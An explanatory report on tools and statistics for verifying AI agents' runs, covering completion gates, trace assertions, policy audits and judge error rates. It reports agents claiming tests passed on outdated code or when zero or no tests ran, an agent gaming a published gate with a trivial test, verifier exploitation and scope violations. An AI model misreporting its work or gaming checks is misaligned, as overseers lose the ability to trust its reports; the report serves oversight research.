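AgentMon Live, which the security company Codenotary released in November 2026, monitors coding agents. It began with Claude Code and soon added OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro (Hall, 2026, *AgentMon Live Widens Its Watch to Codex and Kiro*). Its Done Gate is another borderline case because it examines the session record just before the agent finishes. It looks for failed tests, incomplete tasks, failed subagents and tests that ran before the latest code change.

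The gate needs the session record because the finished code doesn't show whether anyone tested it. Martinelli (2026), in *Hooks That Stop the Agent From Claiming "Done"*, makes this point about an agent's claim that its checks ran and passed. Consider this session:

1. The agent edits the code that calculates refunds.
2. It runs the tests, and they pass.
3. It edits the same code again.
4. It reports that all tests pass.

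The tests did pass, but on an earlier version of the code. A program can detect this from the order of events alone:

```
if the last code change came after the last passing test:
    the test result is out of date
```

The Done Gate then returns the work to the agent, which has to finish it or explain what remains. Here, the agent would need to run the tests again.

Any such rule also has to define what counts as a code change and which tests are relevant to it. If every file counts as code, correcting a typo in the documentation triggers a needless rerun. If only edits made with the agent's editing tool count, the rule misses files that the agent changed with a shell command. A passing test of the login page should not count as a test of a change to the refund calculation. Users can read the Done Gate's source code to find out how it handles these cases.

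A recent test run can also pass without running any tests. Explyt, a software vendor, describes a case from April 2026 in which a Copilot agent ran a test program with a test name that matched nothing. The program ran zero tests and returned the exit code for success, and the agent reported that all tests had passed. A gate that checks only the order of events and the exit code would accept this. It would do better on another of Explyt's cases, because the record would contain no run of the test in question. In that case, a user never gave Codex permission to run a hardware test, but the session summary listed the test as passed.

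The only published figures come from Codenotary and cover one user's first two days with the tool, on nine projects. FOSS Force, which Codenotary sponsors, reports that the Done Gate returned work to the agent 59 times. In 12 of those cases (20%), the agent then did substantial further work, such as completing an unfinished production deployment. The other 47 may include false alarms, quick fixes and honest explanations. The figures also leave out any unfinished jobs that the gate let through, so they don't show how often it raises false alarms or misses unfinished work.

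The gate also misses whatever its records leave out. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Codenotary expands AgentMon Live to track AI coders*, it checks Codex by reading the session files that Codex itself writes. BeforeDone's developer describes that similar tool as a guard against accidental early completion and stale evidence, and warns that it is not an attestation boundary.

### Assertions and written policies

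Trajex runs assertions on a finished trace without a language model. A shop could write:

```
never_before("pay_refund", "confirm_eligibility")
tool_called("pay_refund")
no_loop("pay_refund", max_calls=1)
```

These assertions would catch the skipped check, the missing refund and a double payment. They would miss the overpayment, because Trajex's ready-made assertions test the names, order and number of calls but not their arguments. The first assertion would also pass a run in which the eligibility check returned "not eligible" and the agent paid anyway.

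Trajex can also learn what is normal from a set of good traces and flag departures from it. In one example, it reports a reversed order of steps with 94% confidence, but that figure is the share of good traces that had the usual order, not the probability that the flag is right. If the agent had skipped the eligibility check in the runs that someone chose as good examples, Trajex would learn that skipping it is normal. An optional guard runs the same comparison before each call and can block the call, which makes that part of Trajex a borderline case.

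troy checks a trace against a policy file in which each rule is a short Python expression. A language model adds explanations of what the agent did, but code alone decides whether a step broke a rule. troy also has a guard that can intervene during a run.

If a rule causes an error, troy skips it without a warning, which is risky. Suppose a rule compares the refund amount with $102, but the trace doesn't record amounts. Depending on how the shop wrote the rule, it may fail with an error, and troy would then give the overpayment a clean report. TrueCall's "could not verify" result is much safer.

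Missing labels can have the same effect. One of troy's sample rules flags any step that is marked as requiring approval but has no approval token. If nobody has marked the refund step, the rule won't flag it. troy's connectors for popular agent frameworks add these marks only if the developer writes a function to supply them.

### How Praxen compares a remit with code and logs

Some policies are hard to express in code, so Praxen, from the security company Exabeam, has a language model compare the policy with the evidence. The policy is a document called a Worker Remit, which sets out the agent's mission, tools, permitted contacts, prohibitions and approval requirements. According to Praxen's *Worker Remit* template, the rules should describe what the agent does, not how it does it. For the refund desk, two rules might be "confirm eligibility before every refund" and "never refund more than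 the price less the restocking fee".

Praxen's *Specification* describes the analysis, which works roughly as follows:

1. A coding agent, normally Claude Code, reads the remit and numbers its rules.
2. It surveys the evidence, which can include source code, prompts, configuration files, logs and conversations.
3. It marks each rule as verified, partial, a gap, too vague, or impossible to enforce.
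4. For each problem, it quotes the rule, cites the file and line where possible, and rates the severity.
5. It scores the agent from 0 to 5 in six security categories and combines the scores with fixed weights.
6. Two ordinary programs turn the results into a report.

If the eligibility rule appeared only in the refund agent's prompt, Praxen should report that nothing enforces it. Praxen has found the same weakness in a LangChain database agent, where only the prompt forbids changes to the data.

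Such a finding is useful before the first refund, but it shows only that the agent could skip the check. Teams run Praxen before deployment and on each release, so it mostly checks an agent's design rather than individual runs. If it also has the logs, it can look for the $120 payment. But according to Help Net Security's *Praxen*, the tool only samples large logs, so it could miss a single overpayment.

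Praxen treats a control it can't find as absent. If the payment service caps refunds but none of the files show the cap, Praxen may raise a false alarm. According to Praxen's *Usage* guide, missing evidence is the usual reason scores look lower than they should. Findings from early in a long analysis can also disappear without notice when the model's context window fills up, according to the same guide. Praxen saves a draft to help users recover them.

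Praxen's *Understanding Run-to-Run Variability* acknowledges that repeated runs can also produce different results. With identical evidence, the number of findings at a given severity can change by two or three, and the overall score typically moves by up to 0.3 points and occasionally by 0.5. A shift of two or three findings is large for an agent with only about five critical ones. The guide also contradicts itself by claiming that a real finding will appear in every run while describing a critical finding that appears in one run of three as "often a real edge case".

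When the score matters, the guide recommends running the analysis three times, reporting the median and range, and combining the important findings from all three. Combining the findings should catch more real problems, but it also adds together the false alarms from every run.

Before each release, the developers run a regression suite that tests Praxen on twelve agents. The suite mostly compares Praxen's new results with its earlier ones, so a mistake Praxen made every time would become part of the baseline. But some of the agents have known flaws. The coding agent Devika, for example, has two empty files where its sandbox code should be, and Praxen must report them as critical. The suite shows that Praxen can find certain flaws consistently, but it doesn't measure how many flaws Praxen misses or how many of its findings are wrong.

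### Checking whether the logs are good enough

Tracevity checks whether a trace contains enough information to reconstruct specified facts about the run. It does not judge the agent. A shop could require traces to show the amount and order number of every refund. If a software update stopped recording amounts, Tracevity would report that the new version's traces no longer meet the requirement. It returns a separate result when the evidence is inconclusive.

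AgentDFIR combines scattered logs to reconstruct an attack. (It is listed as AgentTrace on its package page, which is also the name of Khare's recorder.) It accepts seven kinds of records, including *halo-record* logs, records of access permissions and logs of outgoing network traffic. It converts them to one format, checks any hash chains, arranges the events on a timeline and links related ones. It then uses fixed rules to search for six attack patterns, such as instructions hidden in a retrieved document.

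Joining logs makes it possible to compare independent records, as in Zhao's example of the fourth email. But AgentDFIR's rules are designed to detect attacks, and an honest overpayment matches none of them. Its documentation calls the linked events a causal graph, although some links record only that one event followed another. The package page describes the report as "court-ready", but all the project's tests use synthetic data. The test incidents and the detection rules come from the same project, so the tests are poor evidence of how the tool would perform in a real investigation.

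### What the makers have published

An asterisk marks tools that can act before the agent finishes.

| Tool | Input | Method | Language model | Licence | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueCall* | Tool calls, live state | Conditions tested after each call | No | MIT | Maker's claim: every planted failure caught, no false alarms |
| AgentTrail | Declared plan, file changes | Comparison | None mentioned | Open source | No error rate reported |
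| AgentMon Live* | Session record | Rules for unfinished or untested work | Optional second opinion | Apache 2.0 | Maker's claim: 59 flags, 12 followed by substantial work; no error rate |
| Trajex* | Trace | Assertions, learned baselines | No | MIT | No error rate on its package page |
| troy* | Trace, policy file | Python rules | Explanations only | None named in its description | No error rate on its package page |
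| Praxen | Remit, code, logs | Model compares policy with evidence | Yes, for all findings | Open source | Consistency tests; no error rate |
| Tracevity | Trace, list of requirements | Fixed rules | No | Apache 2.0 for the released package | No error rate on its package page |
| AgentDFIR | Seven kinds of logs | Fixed rules | No | Apache 2.0 | Synthetic tests; no error rate |

### What outsiders can do with open code

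With so little published evidence, users have to examine these tools themselves, and openness makes that possible. Reading the rules is the quickest way to find some of the gaps. For example, a user can see without running an experiment that Trajex's assertions don't check the amount of a refund, and a customer could see that a shop's troy policy has no rule about eligibility.

A second advantage is that outsiders can repeat a verdict. troy can apply a new policy to a stored audit without calling a model. If a shop and a customer disagree about a run, both can apply the same rules to the same trace and should get the same answer. Praxen's verdicts can't be repeated this way because only its final formatting step is repeatable. However, each finding cites its evidence, so a reviewer can check it against the cited file without rerunning the analysis.

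Outsiders can also test a tool by planting faults in traces. A shop could copy the trace of a correct refund, remove the eligibility check from one copy, change $102 to $120 in another, and see which copies the tool flags. This would reveal a troy rule that never fires. Repeating the test on many sound and faulty traces would produce the error rates that the makers haven't published. Testers could start with the labelled runs in Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* package, after converting them to each tool's format.

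None of this happens automatically, and public code is no proof that anyone has reviewed it.

### The limits of openness

An open tool can still depend on a closed model. Praxen's developers had to produce new baselines when they moved from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, even though, according to Praxen's changelog, the scan engine was unchanged. A company that compares this year's score with last year's therefore needs to know which model produced each one.

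Published checks are also easier to satisfy without doing the work. An agent that knows a gate requires a test run after the last edit could run one trivial test and pass. It could learn to do this without intending to deceive, much as an agent learned to exploit the Gaia2 verifier during training. A team can reduce this risk by using an open tool but keeping some of its own contracts and planted test cases private, though outsiders then can't inspect those parts.

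A small project may also lose its only maintainer. AgentDFIR has had one release, version 0.1.0, and its page includes a request for donations in cryptocurrency. An open licence allows someone else to take over an abandoned tool, but that person would have to keep up with changes in the agents it monitors. AgentMon Live, for instance, reads records from three agents. Anyone taking over Tracevity would have the released code but not the private repository where its developers work.

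Incompatible formats make it hard to compare the tools. Trajex's developers complain that every agent framework records runs differently, and they created their own format to address this. AgentDFIR and troy also have their own formats, while Tracevity accepts four kinds of trace. The differences are small for simple checks. According to Origin, tool calls everywhere carry an identifier, the tool's name and its arguments. TrueCall's connectors for Claude Code and Codex differ by one line, because the two agents use different names for a tool's result.

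More complex rules are harder to transfer. A troy rule about approvals needs labels that a trace from another tool may not contain, so whoever converts the trace must add them or skip the rule. If troy and Trajex then give different results for a run, the conversion may be the cause. The lack of a common format also makes rules harder to share. In Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026), Justin D'Souza, whose company makes an open-source recorder, calls a standard for detection rules an open problem for this reason.

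## How is a verifier's accuracy measured?

To measure a verifier's error rates, a tester needs runs for which the right verdict is already known. That verdict usually comes from people who have read the run, a program that checks the end state, or a researcher who has planted a fault in a sound run.

People can label any kind of run, but they sometimes disagree. When Wang and colleagues tested judges on phone agents, two to four people labelled each run, and any two agreed on whether it succeeded 88.4% of the time on average. A verifier's explanation can also influence people's labels, as happened with CUAVerifierBench.

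An end-state check applies the same standard to every run, but that standard may be wrong, as in the faulty SWE-bench tests, and the check doesn't examine the steps the agent took. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, a study of agents that work with patient records, Ghafouri (2026) took 38 sound runs and deleted from each a laboratory lookup that had to come before an order, leaving the order in place. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38. If that grader supplied the labels, a verifier that correctly rejected these runs would be counted as raising 38 false alarms.

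A researcher who plants faults in runs knows which runs are faulty and why, without needing anyone to judge them. Software engineers have used this method, called mutation testing, for half a century to check whether their tests catch bugs. Its weakness is that the researcher chooses how often the planted faults occur, and that they may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents really make.

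### Three hundred faults on a support desk

Mohammadi planted faults in the simulated support desk that the refund example comes from. A script handles every request correctly by following the shop's procedure and then either paying the permitted refund or passing the case to a human. Two of the six kinds of request call for a refund (at full price or minus a restocking fee), and the other four don't, for example because the refund period has expired.

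To plant a fault, a program edits the tool calls or the reply in the script and replays the run on a fresh copy of the desk, so the tool results match the edited calls. For example, if an edited call looks up the policy for an invented product, the lookup really fails.

The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults. The table shows how often three judges flagged these runs. The first two both use Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters (14B), and the third uses the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

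| Runs | Request and reply only (14B) | All steps (14B) | All steps (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | 34% | 100% | 94% |
| Paid without checking eligibility | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Paid the full price despite a restocking fee | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped before paying or passing the case on | 100% | 96% | 100% |
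| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 18% | 100% |
| Clean runs | 33% | 0% | 100% |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged. The judge in the first column seems to catch between 34% and 76% of them, but it detects none, because its input is the same for the faulty run and the clean run it was made from:

P(flag | faulty run) = P(flag | request, reply) = P(flag | clean original)

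The judge's 34–76% catch rates only reflect how often it flags such replies when nothing is wrong. Among the clean runs, it flagged 23 of the 34 that ended in a refund, 10 of the 16 where the order had already been refunded, and none of the other 50. Two of the faults occur only where a refund is due, so the judge flagged about three-quarters of them. The other two occur in all six kinds of request, including some that the judge never flags, so its rate there was 34%.

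Mohammadi later reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. This time the judge flagged 20–26% of the cases with these four faults. Its apparent recall fell by up to 54 percentage points, even though it had no ability to detect these faults in either run.

### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with its own clean original:

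Δ = (pairs where only the fault is flagged − pairs where only the original is flagged) / all pairs

One measure of a verifier's accuracy is the rate at which it flags faults minus the rate at which it flags their originals. A verifier that flags every fault and no original scores 1, and one that flags both equally often scores 0.

The judge flagged 74% of the skipped eligibility checks and 74% of the matching originals, a difference of zero. Subtracting its overall false alarm rate of 33% instead would wrongly credit it with 41 points of detection, because that average includes many requests where this fault can't occur.

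The judge that saw only the reply scored 0 on each of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, while the 14B judge that saw every step scored 1.00 on each. On runs that stopped early, the reply-only judge scored 0.66 and the 14B judge scored 0.96. On invented promises, they scored 0.16 and 0.18, respectively.

The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, and scored zero or slightly below on every fault. Yet its F1 score was 0.852, higher than the 0.800 of a rule engine that found two-thirds of the faults with no false alarms. Three-quarters of the runs were faulty, so a program that flagged every run would get an F1 of 0.857. The 8B judge's flags did not help tell faulty runs from clean ones, but its other answers carried some information, since it named the right step in 222 of its 297 detections.

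A judge that sees every step can still miss faults if it isn't told to check each one. Mohammadi showed the 14B judge every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It still caught every refund paid without a check or in the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 requests for the policy of an invented product and 6 of 50 repeated order lookups. Telling the judge to check each step without showing it the steps did not help it catch these faults, as expected from the derivation.

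No judge handled the invented promises well. One run ended with the claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which nothing in the record mentioned. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. Mohammadi had used only four invented sentences for the 50 planted faults. The judge flagged the one about a voucher 8 times out of 8 and the other three once in 42. The score of 0.18 therefore depends mainly on how often the voucher sentence came up, and is a poor measure of how well the judge catches invented promises in general.

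A verifier can also detect a fault but get its type wrong. The 14B judge that saw every step found 257 of the 300 faults but named the wrong type for 74 of those it found. This matters if the shop uses the verdicts to decide which team should look at a run.

### What scripted runs leave out

Mohammadi's rule engine has no rule against looking up the order twice, so it missed all 50 faults of that type. Adding a rule that required the script's exact sequence of steps caught all 50, with no false alarms on the clean runs. But a real agent doesn't always follow the script, and in the 60 runs where a model operated the desk, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. Many of these 27 runs handed a case to a human more than once, or did so without checking eligibility first.

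The judge also did worse on the real agent's mistakes than on planted ones. The original rules identified 13 of the 60 runs as faulty, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge that saw every step flagged 6 of them, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same series of tests. The 7 it missed ended in replies that sounded like a resolution, which the planted versions never did. The sample is small, and the same model both operated the desk and judged it, but the gap suggests that a judge's detection rate on planted faults may not predict its rate on real ones.

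The figures also come from one simulated desk and two small models that run on a single workstation. The reply-only judge would score zero with any model, because its input is identical. The other scores could be very different with a stronger judge.

Ghafouri avoids some of these limits. The study used 416 planted faults, such as a tenfold overdose or an order for the wrong patient, to test six judges with up to 120 billion parameters. Of the 193 clean originals, 137 came from real agents and 56 from scripts, though nearly all the medication orders were scripted. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields in a request, to check whether the judges were reacting to the editing itself.

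The results follow the same pattern. These are averages over the six judges, all told to check each step, for faults that don't change the final answer:

| What the judge saw | Paired discrimination | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 39% |
| Plus the results of those calls | 0.81 | 7% |

When the judges saw only the answer, they still flagged 79% of the 12 faults that could cause the most serious harm. All 12 belong to types that never changed the answer, so this figure again reflects no detection. Adding the agent's reasoning to the evidence didn't help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing that the agent had misreported a value.

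Ghafouri also reports that the judges and a rule-based checker together caught 97% of the faults. The checker tests for largely the same kinds of faults that Ghafouri planted, including skipped laboratory checks and wrong doses, so the combination could catch a much smaller share of unanticipated faults.

### Why half the flags may be wrong

On Mohammadi's test set, every flag from the 14B judge that saw all the steps was correct. But three-quarters of those runs were faulty. In ordinary use, the share of flags that are right is

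s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of runs that are faulty, r is the judge's recall and f is its false alarm rate. The recall was 257 out of 300, or 0.857. The measured false alarm rate was zero, but 100 clean runs can't rule out a true rate as high as 3.6%.

Suppose 5% of the shop's 10,000 runs are faulty. The judge catches about 428 of those 500. If its false alarm rate really is 3.6%, it also flags about 344 of the 9,500 sound runs, so only about 55% of its flags are correct.

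The 3.6% comes from asking how high the true rate could be without making the result too surprising. If the rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n clean runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

f = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 100, that gives 3.6%. A single false alarm also makes a big difference at this sample size. When Mohammadi took a majority vote of three verdicts from the same model, the vote produced one false alarm in 100 clean runs. That lowered the estimated share of flags that were correct, at a 5% fault rate, from 100% to 82%.

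| Clean runs tested, no false alarms | Highest plausible false alarm rate | Share of flags that are right, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 55% |
| 735 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 3,700 | 0.1% | 98% |

(The last column keeps the recall at 0.857 and the share of faulty runs at 5%.)

The same formula applies to false acceptances. To show that a verifier passes fewer than 1% of faulty runs, a tester needs about 370 faulty runs, and the verifier must catch them all. If 5% of ordinary runs are faulty, people would have to label about 7,400 runs to find that many. Planting faults takes far less work, but 370 variations on four sentences would not be an adequate test.

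These limits hold only for runs like the ones tested. In the 60 runs by a real agent, the 14B judge flagged 4 of the 47 that the rule engine had passed. Each of the four contained a repeated call, so it is debatable whether those runs were sound. If all four were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be 8.5%, well above the limit from the scripted runs, and about 35% of the flags would be right.

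### When five people disagree

Some questions have no agreed answer to measure against. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents respect limits on what they may touch. In each of 30 tasks, an agent checks the security of a website and has to find a hidden piece of text. The agent can only reach the text by breaking a stated rule, such as a ban on changing who owns a helpdesk ticket, so submitting the text proves that it broke the rule.

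An agent can also break the rule without submitting anything. In 1,440 runs by eight models, the submitted text proved 227 violations, and a judge built on Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 331 more. In 46 of those 331, the hidden text appeared in a tool result, which confirms the violation. The other 285 count as violations only if the judge was right.

To check the judge, five people each marked the forbidden tool calls in 100 runs. A run counted as a violation if at least three of them had marked a call in it. The published figures give this breakdown:

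| Annotators who saw a violation | Runs | Judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 57 | 57 |
| Three or four | 17 | 17 |
| One or two | 15 | 8 |
| None | 11 | 1 |

The judge matched the annotators on 67 of the 68 runs where they were unanimous. Measured against the annotators' majority verdict, it caught all 74 violations but passed only 17 of the 26 runs without one, a specificity of 65.4%. Eight of its nine false alarms were on runs where one or two annotators had also seen a violation.

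The specificity therefore depends heavily on how the researchers combined the votes. If they had counted a run as a violation whenever any annotator marked a call, the same 100 verdicts would have given a specificity of 91% and a recall of 92%. A client who wants to hear about every possible breach might prefer that rule, while a company deciding whether to withdraw an agent might prefer the researchers' rule.

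On contested runs, then, a judge's "errors" partly reflect how strict it is. Caldwell and colleagues report unanimous and contested runs separately, which is more informative than a single accuracy figure. Their breakdown also shows how little evidence there is on the unanimous runs, where one false alarm in 11 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 41%.

The researchers had access to these 100 runs while developing the judge, so they arranged a second check on new ones. One expert labelled 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed, without seeing the verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations in the 50 passed runs. If the same share of the 331 flags is right, about 238 are real violations, and the total falls from 558 to about 465. Because the expert checked only 50 passed runs, the judge could still have missed violations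 in up to 7% of the 882 runs it passed, which would add about 63.

### From single verdicts to rates and rankings

A shop that knows its judge's error rates can correct the totals. The correction comes from epidemiology, where it is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true fault rate = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating r and f from runs that both people and the judge have labelled. It also proposes reporting the result with a confidence interval, which most evaluations leave out.

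Caldwell and colleagues apply the correction using the recall (100%) and false alarm rate (9.5%) from the second check. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge flagged 22.7% of the runs in which the agent had not submitted the text. The corrected rate is (22.7 − 9.5) / (100 − 9.5), or 14.6%. When proven violations are also counted, the correction raises the estimated share of runs in which the model kept to the rules from 70.0% to 77.4%.

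The denominator, r − f, is called Youden's J. It measures the same thing as paired discrimination, but without matching the runs. When J is small, the correction magnifies every error in the estimates. When J is about zero, as with Mohammadi's 8B judge, no correction can recover the true rate.

People often use judges to compare agents, and a judge may rank agents well even if its rates are off. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing how each of the 30 judges in their phone-agent study ranked 24 "agents" with the ranking from human labels. Each "agent" was one of four models on one of six benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

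More accurate judges generally ranked the agents better. The correlation between a judge's accuracy on single runs and the quality of its ranking was 0.89. For F1 it was 0.90, and for precision (here, the share of accepted runs that had really succeeded) it was zero. Four of the 30 judges show why:

| Judging method and model | Accuracy | False acceptances | False alarms | Rank correlation | Average error in success rate |
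|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 15% | 4% | 0.97 | 6 points |
| AgentRewardBench's, Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 13% | 8% | 0.97 | 4 points |
| SPA-Bench's, Qwen2.5-VL | 80% | 40% | 2% | 0.92 | 17 points |
| AndroidArena's, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 7% | 33% | 0.69 | 15 points |

The judge in the last row has the highest precision of the four but ranks the agents least accurately. The judge above it accepts 40% of failed runs and misstates success rates by 17 points on average, but it still ranks the agents in nearly the right order.

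This ranking task was fairly easy because the agents' success rates, according to the human labels, ranged from 14% to 89%. Each model appears six times, so some of the differences reflect the difficulty of the benchmarks. The result doesn't show that a judge with 90% accuracy could separate two agents whose success rates are three points apart.

Precision may matter more when developers use the verdicts to train an agent, because every false acceptance rewards a failure. Wang and colleagues trained a small phone agent on rewards from different judges. Two of the judges were equally accurate (88.8%), but one had a precision of 94% and the other 80%. At its best, the agent trained with the more precise judge solved 42.6% of the easier tasks, compared with 39.9% for the other. By the end of training, the two agents were level on the full set of tasks, so the researchers call this result only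 suggestive.

Why can a judge with many errors still rank well? If it accepts a share a of successful runs and a share b of failed ones, an agent with true success rate θ gets a score of

b + (a − b) × θ

If a is larger than b and both are the same for every agent, a better agent gets a higher expected score. The last two judges in the table have almost the same a − b, at 58 and 60 points, yet one ranks the agents much better than the other. Some of that difference may be chance, since each agent has only 19 to 67 runs, but the more likely cause is that the Claude judge's error rates vary more from agent to agent.

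*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how such differences can distort comparisons between models. The judges in the study marked two models' answers to exam questions rather than agents' runs, but the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates can then reverse their ranking. In one such case, the corrected scores ranked the worse model higher, with apparent confidence. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a worse comparison than the raw scores did.

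Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before applying the same correction to several models. ScopeBench applies one pair of error rates to all eight models, but its second check included only about six flagged runs per model, far too few to tell whether the judge's error rates are similar across models.

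## Does measured accuracy hold when conditions change?

A verifier's error rates can change after a team measures them, even if nobody edits the verifier's prompts or rules. This can happen when the team replaces the agent, wraps several tools in one function to shorten the log, or moves the judge to a newer model.

### The same runs with steps hidden

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested what happens when only the record changes. They took 2,203 cases from four benchmarks, which test whether judges can assess single steps, spot unsafe behaviour, choose the better of two runs, and notice when an agent has obeyed instructions hidden in a tool's output. No agent ran again. A program made up to three reduced versions of each record:

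- **Merged steps:** a stretch of tool calls appears as one larger action.
- **Delegated work:** a stretch of tool calls is out of sight, as if a subagent had done it.
- **Shortened history:** the earlier part of the run is missing, but recent events remain, including the last tool call and its result.

In each version, a marker replaces the hidden events. In the refund desk example, a record with merged steps might contain only the request, a marker and the reply, so a refund that skipped the eligibility check would look the same as a correct one.

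Seven models judged the records under four protocols. In the first, the model gave its verdict in one pass. In the second, it first decided whether the visible evidence was sufficient, and abstained if not. In the third, it could ask for the events behind one marker. In the fourth, it reviewed its verdict from the second protocol without new evidence.

Of the verdicts that were right on the full record, 31.0% became wrong or unusable with merged steps, 30.9% with delegated work and 20.3% with shortened history. The first two figures are probably so close because the changes are almost the same, with both replacing a block of tool calls with a marker. The study also replaced old history with only a marker, while real systems often use a summary, which could help a judge or mislead it.

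### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

These totals combine two very different results. The table separates them, as shares of the verdicts that were right on the full record. (The figures for delegated work are within about one point of those for merged steps.)

| Protocol | Merged steps: wrong | Merged steps: no verdict | Shortened history: wrong | Shortened history: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
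| Direct | 15.8% | 0.7% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Sufficiency check | 10.6% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Request for hidden events | 17.5% | 7.5% | 13.2% | 5.0% |
| Second review | 9.4% | 39.9% | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| All | 13.4% | 17.7% | 12.2% | 8.0% |

The direct protocol is the most robust by the totals, and the second review is the least. But a shop can see when a verdict is missing and send the run to a person, while it can't tell a wrong verdict from a right one. Abstaining is correct if the record no longer shows whether the agent confirmed eligibility. These abstentions take up a reviewer's time, as VeriCUA's do.

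Gemini 3.7 Flash's results show how misleading the totals can be. Under the second review protocol, it lost 95.1% of its correct verdicts on one benchmark when steps were merged, and restoring the hidden steps recovered 99.2% of those lost verdicts. Across all benchmarks, 91.4% of its losses under this protocol were missing verdicts.

Some missing verdicts aren't justified abstentions, though. The count includes malformed answers, and the protocol that lets the model request hidden events doesn't allow abstentions, so its 7.5% rate of missing verdicts must have another cause. A judge can also abstain when the visible evidence is enough to decide. Sheshanarayana and Goli don't separate these cases from justified abstentions.

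The wrong verdicts mostly favour the agent. On the two benchmarks with binary verdicts (safe or unsafe, pass or fail), the direct protocol with steps hidden accepted 41.3% of the faulty runs it had correctly rejected on the full record. It rejected only 6.6% of the sound runs it had correctly accepted. The hidden steps may often have contained the fault, leaving nothing that looked wrong. A team that merges tool calls to tidy its logs could therefore miss many more faults without noticing any change.

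Letting the judge request the hidden events helped only to a limited extent. When steps were merged, the models requested them in only 43% of cases. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest of the seven, did much better than most of the others under this protocol, losing only 3–11% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark.

### How much of the loss comes from missing evidence?

Restoring the hidden events recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. A perfectly stable judge would have recovered all of them, because the judges had already given the right verdict on the same evidence.

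In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli also asked the judges again with the events still hidden. This recovered 22–33% of the lost verdicts. Restoring the order of actions and the names of the tools recovered 34–54%, and restoring everything recovered 74–83%. The missing evidence clearly matters, and a log that keeps tool names but drops arguments and results supplies only part of it.

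Out of 1,000 right verdicts, merging steps lost 310, and restoring the full information recovered about 272 of them. But after restoration, about 37 of the other 690 became wrong or missing. In total, about 75 of the original 1,000 were wrong or missing even though the judge had the full information again. Some of the 31% loss therefore comes from unstable judges, or from their sensitivity to how the record is laid out.

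The loss rate also leaves out verdicts that changed from wrong to right, so it overstates the net fall in accuracy. A low loss rate doesn't prove that a judge is good, because a judge that passes every run never loses a right verdict. On one of the benchmarks, most of the judges had a balanced accuracy of only 51–66% on the full record, and chance would give 50%.

### A limit on false alarms

A company can instead decide how many false alarms it will tolerate and set the verifier's threshold to match. *E-valuator* describes a way to do this for any verifier that scores a run after each step. The method is mainly meant to stop failing runs early, but it also works on the scores from a finished run.

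Repeated checking makes the threshold hard to choose. If each of ten checks had an independent 5% chance of flagging a sound run, about 40% of sound runs would be flagged at least once.

Accurate probabilities don't solve the problem either. Suppose a verifier correctly gives 19,800 runs a 0.5% chance of success and another 200 runs a 50% chance. Then 99 runs in the first group and 100 in the second succeed. Rejecting every run with a chance below 1% rejects 99 of the 199 successful runs.

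The method works as follows:

1. Collect runs with known outcomes, called calibration runs, and split them in half.
2. Use the first half to learn which sequences of scores are typical of failed runs.
3. For each successful run in the second half, compute a suspicion value after every step and keep the highest.
4. Set a threshold c near the top of those highest values, and flag any later run that ever exceeds it.

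The suspicion value after step t is a ratio of probabilities:

M_t = p(scores so far | failure) / p(scores so far | success)

The method estimates it with a simple classifier. If g is the classifier's estimate of the chance of success, given the scores so far, and π is the share of calibration runs that succeeded, then

M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

Suppose 80% of the shop's runs succeed, and after two poor scores the classifier estimates a 40% chance of success. Then M = (0.6/0.4) × (0.8/0.2) = 6, so these scores are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

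The guarantee has two parts, α and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs,

P(a successful run ever exceeds c) ≤ α

δ allows for the chance of drawing an unlucky set of calibration runs. Averaged over all possible sets of calibration runs, the false alarm rate is at most α + δ. Setting a usable threshold requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs in the second half.

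If the shop sets both α and δ to 5%, it needs at least 59 successful runs, because with fewer the method would never flag anything. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest value that any of them reached, and with 100 it is the second highest. If the top three values among those 100 were 9.1, 7.4 and 5.0, the threshold would be 7.4, and the method would not flag the run with a value of 6.

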